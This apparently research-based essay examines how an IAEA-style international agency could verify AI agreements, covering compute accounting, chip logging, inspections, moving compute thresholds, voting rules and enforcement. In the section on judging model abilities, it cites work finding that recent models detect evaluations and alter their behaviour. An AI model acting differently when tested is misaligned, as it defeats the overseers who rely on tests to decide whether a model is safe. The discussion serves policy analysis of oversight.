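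Power meters and other sensors could show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would then compare the total with the jobs the operator had declared:

*unexplained compute = compute estimated from sensors − declared compute*

This works like the balance at a fuel factory and has the same weakness. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent (an invented figure), the error at the 100,000-chip cluster could equal the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors are best suited to cases where a small undeclared share is not a major concern.

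Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs were genuine. They could rerun random pieces of a training run on their own machines and compare the results. If an operator divided a run into 1,000 pieces and 50 were false, 58 reruns would give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece, using about 6 per cent of the original computation. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so two correct runs can give slightly different results. Researchers do not yet have complete tests for forged records.

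Another layer would use network taps, devices that record samples of the data passing between chips. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

The last technical layer is a logging system inside the chip that produces a signed record of every job. This would give chips something like the lasting trace that uranium leaves naturally, and give inspectors more information than any outside sensor. But inspectors would be relying on hardware that the inspected country might have designed, made or tampered with. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security features of this general kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion.

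They conclude that states could probably circumvent all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, with another $2–10 million expected for hardware methods more broadly. The IAEA spends about €172 million a year on safeguards that already work.

### What a visit can settle

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor continuously. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The scale's designers consider the top level, which includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

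Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimated that chip inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less. The estimate covered only the inspections themselves and assumed that the rules would apply only to large-scale development in data centres. Chip sales have also since grown several times over.

Whether visits are enough depends on what the rule says.

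| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| A limit on how many chips a country owns | The number of chips, including any in hidden clusters |
| A limit on the size of training runs | The number of chips and what they compute |
| A ban on models with certain abilities | All of that, and what each model can do |

The first rule is the closest to nuclear safeguards, and existing methods could do much to verify it. It is also the least selective, because it would restrict medical research as much as dangerous work. As a compromise, the draft treaty would limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could then learn something about what a cluster could do by examining its cables and switches, which is much easier than following its calculations.

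### A threshold that moves

A limit on training runs needs a numerical threshold, which people often compare with the IAEA's significant quantity. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, depends on physics and changes little, whereas a compute threshold is an indirect measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a compute threshold because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about the danger itself.

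Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a 3-fold improvement each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. A 2025 study from the same group, based on a wider set of tests, found a somewhat higher rate.

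The table shows how two years of such progress affect a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The last row assumes the same 100,000-chip cluster and a 95 per cent chance of detection.

| | At the start | After 2 years at 3-fold a year | After 2 years at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP for the same performance | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 3,600 | 900 |
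| Random checks to notice that many missing | fewer than 10 | 84 | 335 |

If plutonium improved 3-fold a year like this, the 8 kg needed for a bomb would fall to about 900 grams after two years and 100 grams after four. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, so the number of missing chips that matters would fall more quickly than the table shows. The number of random checks needed stays manageable. The greater difficulty is that 900 chips are much easier to hide than 32,000, and many more companies can afford them.

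*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. The European Union can already revise its threshold quickly. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can change that figure without the full legislative process. An international agreement would probably move more slowly. The Agency took six years to go from the discovery of Iraq's programme to the Additional Protocol, and in that time a 3-fold annual improvement in efficiency would cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of about 730.

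Whether governments should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, they have to keep lowering the threshold, and it will eventually cover ordinary computers. If they only want to examine the most advanced models first, they can raise it as the leading developers use more compute. Baker and colleagues prefer the second aim. They doubt that anyone can permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, and would use the time gained to prepare defences against it.

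### Secrets that fit on a drive

West Germany and Japan worried that nuclear inspectors would leak commercial secrets. AI inspections could expose more, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, while a nuclear inspector who measured fuel rods did not get a working reactor. Training methods and customers' data would also be valuable to rivals. A monitoring device could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage.

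Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors test models without seeing them. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for safety tests with the developer Anthropic. If neither side trusted the chips, they could build a small data centre together. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the inspected side would control everything that left the building. The output could be a single yes or no, which is one bit of information, compared with 16 trillion bits in a two-terabyte model.

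A single yes-or-no answer would not tell inspectors much. If the answer were no, they would want to know why, and each further answer would reveal more confidential information. Human experts can follow up on a surprising result, but they would remember what they had seen. AI systems might do the same work and have their memories erased afterwards, though it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

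Declaring the location of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But both countries could deter an attack. A weaker state might fear, as Iran has, that telling inspectors about a site will get it bombed. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and policy work could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

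### Judging what a model can do

Two good laboratories that measure the same uranium should get nearly the same answer. Tests of an AI model's abilities are less conclusive. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon during a test, inspectors know it can do so, but if it doesn't, somebody with better instructions or tools might still get that help from it.

A model may also behave differently during a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites evidence that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Rost contrasts such models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so a court could fix the problem by ordering disclosure, whereas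 inspectors of an advanced model could receive full disclosure and still not know what the model can do.

The Agency has faced a milder version of this problem with documents about bomb design, where experts have to judge what a drawing was for. AI inspectors would have to make judgements like that routinely. This would require specialists in machine learning, biology and computer security, whom the companies under inspection also want to hire.

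Verification could still establish that a developer ran the agreed tests on the right model and reported the true scores. But the tests must be good for their scores to show whether the model is safe to release, and Baker and colleagues leave test quality as a separate, unsolved problem.

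## What does the record mean for the design of an AI agency?

Even if inspectors could prove that a developer had run the agreed tests, governments would still have to decide who writes the tests, who pays for the inspections and what happens when a developer fails. Proposals for an AI agency differ mainly on these questions.

### Three proposals

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee superintelligence projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security", as *International AI Institutions* quotes them. Like the IAEA, this agency would have inspectors, but its powers would go further, because the IAEA cannot order a state to switch off a reactor.

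Belfield's agency would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and share the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then pool their data and methods. Next, governments would agree on common standards at AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies had kept their promises, mostly from published documents and remote monitoring. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last phase. He would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the NPT, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

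Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 to certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and an international body would check that its oversight met a common standard. Members would put up trade barriers against countries that had no certificate or whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. The proposal is modelled on the international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. Companies would show their secrets only to their own government's regulator, which Trager and his co-authors consider an advantage over the IAEA's approach. Belfield sees certifying countries and inspecting companies as points on a spectrum. The proposed body could also do the monitoring for governments that lacked the skills.

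### The critics and the replies

Bill Drexel and Michael Depp argue that even if inspections worked technically, governments would find it prohibitively hard to negotiate oversight this intrusive. The Agency's history supports them, since in 1961 its members would accept rules only for small reactors, even after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger. Governments negotiating over AI have no comparable disaster to point to.

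Röhrlich thinks this story about Hiroshima is too simple. It took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and several people involved doubted they could stop the bomb from spreading at all. They were about as uncertain as policymakers are about AI today. She also disputes that nuclear technology had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, since most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line was. But she adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. So an AI agency may be easier to create than Drexel and Depp think, but it may also be weaker than its supporters hope.

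Stewart objects that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. He suggests instead copying the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess whether a country is ready to regulate and protect a nuclear programme. Governments could start such missions for AI quickly. However, the missions would reveal little about a government or company that had something to hide, because the host invites the team and can ignore its advice.

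The hardest criticism to answer concerns enforcement. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) both depend on the great powers to act on their findings. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Syria had Russia's support, and the Security Council took no stronger measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil still wants international agreements on AI, but thinks they need only last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. The nuclear record looks better by that standard, since Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 deal for more than three years.

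Belfield replies to the first two objections. He sees "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the key states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects tests of new models to show how serious the threat is. But governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still refuse to let foreigners inspect it. He answers that only the finished model is intangible, because training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. The compute needed for the same performance already falls to about a third each year, so his agency could watch the largest projects but would struggle to stop others from catching up later.

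Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* draws a mainly organisational lesson from the IAEA: its staff have enough independence, legitimacy and technical skill for governments to take their findings seriously. The paper contrasts the agency with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 countries for which Bryson served as an expert. The first Trump administration insisted on terms that ruled out developing high-level norms or policy, and the partnership's steering committee took these to mean that the experts could not study governance at all. At one annual meeting, the members spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one member to admit a new country. This is a frustrated insider's account, but it describes a body with plenty of expertise and no authority to use it. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, could contradict the United States over Iraq in 2003 because they had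 a mandate to investigate for themselves.

### Promotion and policing

Harry Law and Lewis Ho asked in 2023 whether the IAEA's dual mandate could be a model for AI, and Belfield thinks it could. The Agency can promote nuclear technology fairly safely because its uses in hospitals and on farms do not require enrichment plants. In AI, the most useful model may also be the most dangerous one, and an agency charged with spreading frontier models would find it awkward to hold one back. The AI industry also does not need an agency to promote it, since AI is already spreading without one and power reactors spread with little help from the IAEA.

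A better argument for offering benefits is that, without them, most countries would have little reason to pay for inspecting American and Chinese data centres. Gomes cites a count in which the United States and China had 49 cloud regions with AI chips and the rest of the world had 52. Only 30 countries had any. An AI agency could offer the others computing time, training for regulators, and medical or farming tools built on models that had already passed safety tests. France's summit organiser has called for something similar, including a €500 million fund for public-interest AI.

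The IAEA's budget disputes suggest that governments will tie money for inspection to money for aid whether or not one agency does both. One board could therefore oversee both, but the staff who hand out aid should have no say in safety decisions. Inspectors should also see each request for aid, in case it reveals a government's plans.

### Narrow rules that can widen

Belfield offers the IAEA's gradual growth as a model for AI, but the Agency took 40 years to get the Additional Protocol, and AI changes far faster than that. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

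Starting with narrow rules still makes sense, since governments probably wouldn't agree to anything else. Most of the IAEA's delays came later, when it needed a signature from each state for every improvement. An AI treaty could avoid this by separating the basic promise, which governments would ratify once, from technical rules that members could revise by vote.

Two existing bodies show how much the procedure for changing rules matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, changes its lists only by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates single-handedly. The International Maritime Organization, one of Trager's models, sets a date on which a change to its main safety treaty takes effect unless enough members object. Members that don't respond are counted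 as consenting, so a slow parliament in one country does not delay the change for everyone. Governments may be wary of signing a treaty that others can change, but they could keep the right to opt out if they also gave up the benefits.

Incident reporting may be the best rule for an AI agency to start with. Only five months after Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed on a treaty to give early warning of nuclear accidents. Governments can accept such a treaty much more easily than inspections, because it commits them to sharing bad news that may soon reach their neighbours anyway. But a reporting rule does nothing about incidents that a developer fails to notice or decides to hide.

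### Whether the leading powers must admit inspectors

If an AI agency exempted the United States and China from inspection, much as the nuclear regime exempts the leading powers, it would inspect only about a tenth of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. That might be enough if the aim were only to stop other countries from catching up. But an agency meant to prevent accidents or loss of control would have to inspect the most advanced projects, which are mostly in the two exempt countries. Other governments would also remember that the NPT's nuclear powers promised disarmament talks but were given no deadline.

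The two leaders could inspect each other. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's sites, sometimes at short notice. Wasil and colleagues report that under the first treaty, inspectors stayed around the clock at certain facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Such an arrangement needs only two countries to agree and places the same burden on both, but it breaks down if either stops taking part. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its part in the latest treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would still respect the limits on weapons.

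The IAEA's 1970s compromise with Western Europe is another possible model. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the Agency checked their findings. Similarly, American and Chinese regulators could inspect their own companies while international staff took their own measurements at randomly selected sites. This would combine Belfield's inspections with Trager's national regulators, and most commercial secrets would stay in their own country. But if the international staff could only read the national regulators' reports, they would be trusting the governments they were supposed to check.

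### Chips as a reward

Trade was a stronger incentive than aid for countries to accept nuclear inspection, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also relies on trade. Chips suit this approach well. Belfield writes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones, much as reactor owners have to keep buying fuel.

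The threat of losing this trade could make up for weak enforcement. Suppose a forbidden AI project is worth 100 to a government, which would lose 300 if it were caught and stopped, and which puts the chance of this at 18 per cent. On average it gains 28 by going ahead (82 per cent of 100, minus 18 per cent of 300). If being caught also meant losing future chips worth 200, it would lose 8 on average. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on suppliers actually stopping the sales.

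American chip policy now works differently. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries. A reward for good behaviour would need published conditions that any country could meet, like those of the IAEA's fuel bank. The United States would then have to allow some sales it would rather block.

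This kind of pressure may not work on China for long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China can buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He says Chinese firms have ordered few because the country is building its own chips, though he thinks China is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, and Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a highly capable model despite severe export restrictions. A chip agreement also can't put much pressure on the United States, which controls most of the supply. Trager's trade barriers could in principle affect both countries, because both sell abroad, but their trading partners would have to risk a trade war.

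### Who declares a breach

The IAEA's Board decides by simple majority. The table shows whether the nine decisions listed earlier, on North Korea, Syria and Iran, would have passed under other voting rules if members had voted the same way.

| Rule | Decisions that would have passed |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast (the actual rule) | 9 of 9 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 9 of 9 |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | 3 of 9 |
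| Majority, with a veto for the five nuclear-weapon states | 3 of 9 |
| No votes against | 1 of 9 |

How a voting rule treats abstentions therefore matters more than whether it requires a half or two-thirds. If the Board had needed two-thirds of its full membership, the referral of Iran in September 2026 would have failed by one vote. An AI agency could safely require two-thirds of votes cast, which might reassure governments that fear a narrow majority. A veto for the leading powers would probably make findings against them or their friends impossible.

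The treaty should also define a breach, which the IAEA's Statute never did. It could list a few grades of breach, from late paperwork to a forbidden training run, and set a deadline for each. The IAEA's Board can delay a report by not voting on it. The AI agency could instead send its staff's findings to all members after 30 days unless the board voted to hold them back. The board would then have to defend a delay in public. Inspectors would also be less open to accusations of acting for a government if the staff published their evidence separately from the board's decision.

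### Acting without the Security Council

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can both veto Security Council action, so referring either one to the Council would achieve nothing. Each would have to rely mainly on its ability to respond in kind, by resuming its own work if inspectors reported that the other had begun a forbidden training run. This deters cheating only if the warning comes early enough. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish four runs of 10^26 FLOP in the four months that the IAEA's Board took to report Iran to the Council in 2006.

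AI has one advantage over the nuclear cases. Governments ran the secret weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya and Iran, so no domestic authority was going to stop them. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and a company that breaks an international rule may well be deceiving its own government too. That government could fine the company, halt the training run or, as Belfield suggests, cut off its chips, all under domestic law. The agency's evidence would help it do this. Domestic enforcement would not work, however, if the government wanted the forbidden model for itself.

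Smaller countries depend on imported chips, and suppliers could stop selling to them without asking the Security Council. If suppliers promised in advance to do this after any formal finding of a violation, it would be harder for them to excuse a friendly government. Some might still ignore the promise, as Russia and China have ignored the restored UN sanctions on Iran.

### Money and secrets

The IAEA's two largest contributors, the United States and China, have been paying late. An AI agency would mainly be inspecting these same two countries, so either could weaken the inspectors by delaying a payment. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by the researcher Rumman Chowdhury that companies pay for a global body without attaching conditions. A small charge on chip sales would be harder to withhold than a yearly payment. Replacing 4 million chips would cost roughly $120 billion,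 and a 0.2 per cent charge on sales of that size would raise $240 million, more than the IAEA spends on safeguards. Governments would have to collect the charge by law, and the agency would need a reserve for years when sales fell.

Concerns about secrecy could stop governments from agreeing to inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and defectors had to expose the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the convention to protect companies' confidential information. AI companies have at least as much to lose, so an agency would probably have to accept Trager's principle that models and training data stay in their own country. It would also need a secure way to receive tips from intelligence services, and enough evidence of its own to recognise false ones.

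### If a site is attacked or a member leaves

A treaty could forbid attacks on inspected sites, to ease the fear that declaring a data centre will help an enemy bomb it. India and Pakistan made such a promise about their nuclear plants in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. A ban could not stop a determined attacker, but it would settle beforehand whether the agency should condemn an attack, which Iran and the IAEA are still arguing about. The treaty should also specify what happens to inspections after an attack. For example, the state might have to submit a written report within days and allow a visit once the site was safe.

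The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice, which is enough time for the cluster of 100,000 chips to complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI treaty could require longer notice and continued inspection of any chips a country had bought as a member, just as the IAEA's older agreements continue to apply to the material they cover. A state that had decided to leave might ignore these rules, but other members would then have clear grounds to stop selling it chips before it had finished building anything.

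### Where governments and companies stand

As of early December 2026, no international body has a legal right to inspect an AI developer, and the binding rules are national or regional. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). American export controls are also law, but they regulate who can get chips, not how safely anyone uses them.

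The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety, but nothing they have announced would let either inspect the other's developers. Their presidents announced an AI safety channel in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called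 for coordination on AI risks, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump told other leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His government prefers to work with selected partners. Four days earlier, it had signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine of them, including Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration covers the protection of sensitive technology and supply chains. The signatories could one day agree on safety conditions for buying chips, as the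 Nuclear Suppliers Group did for nuclear exports, but China did not sign the declaration.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House in September that commits them to voluntary safety measures but has no formal means of enforcement. Anthropic also promised that month to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could see far more than visiting inspectors, but a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge whenever it likes, unlike a state with a safeguards agreement.

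No agency like the IAEA exists for AI yet, only proposals. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, also want governments to draw on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which can assess evidence but not inspect anyone. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for a slower and better coordinated AI race. In his *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this call but asked for practical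 solutions.

OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The company argues that its September pause in training and testing its most powerful models was costly, and that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind. That would work only if each company knew its competitors were also keeping to the limits, and nobody currently has the authority to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
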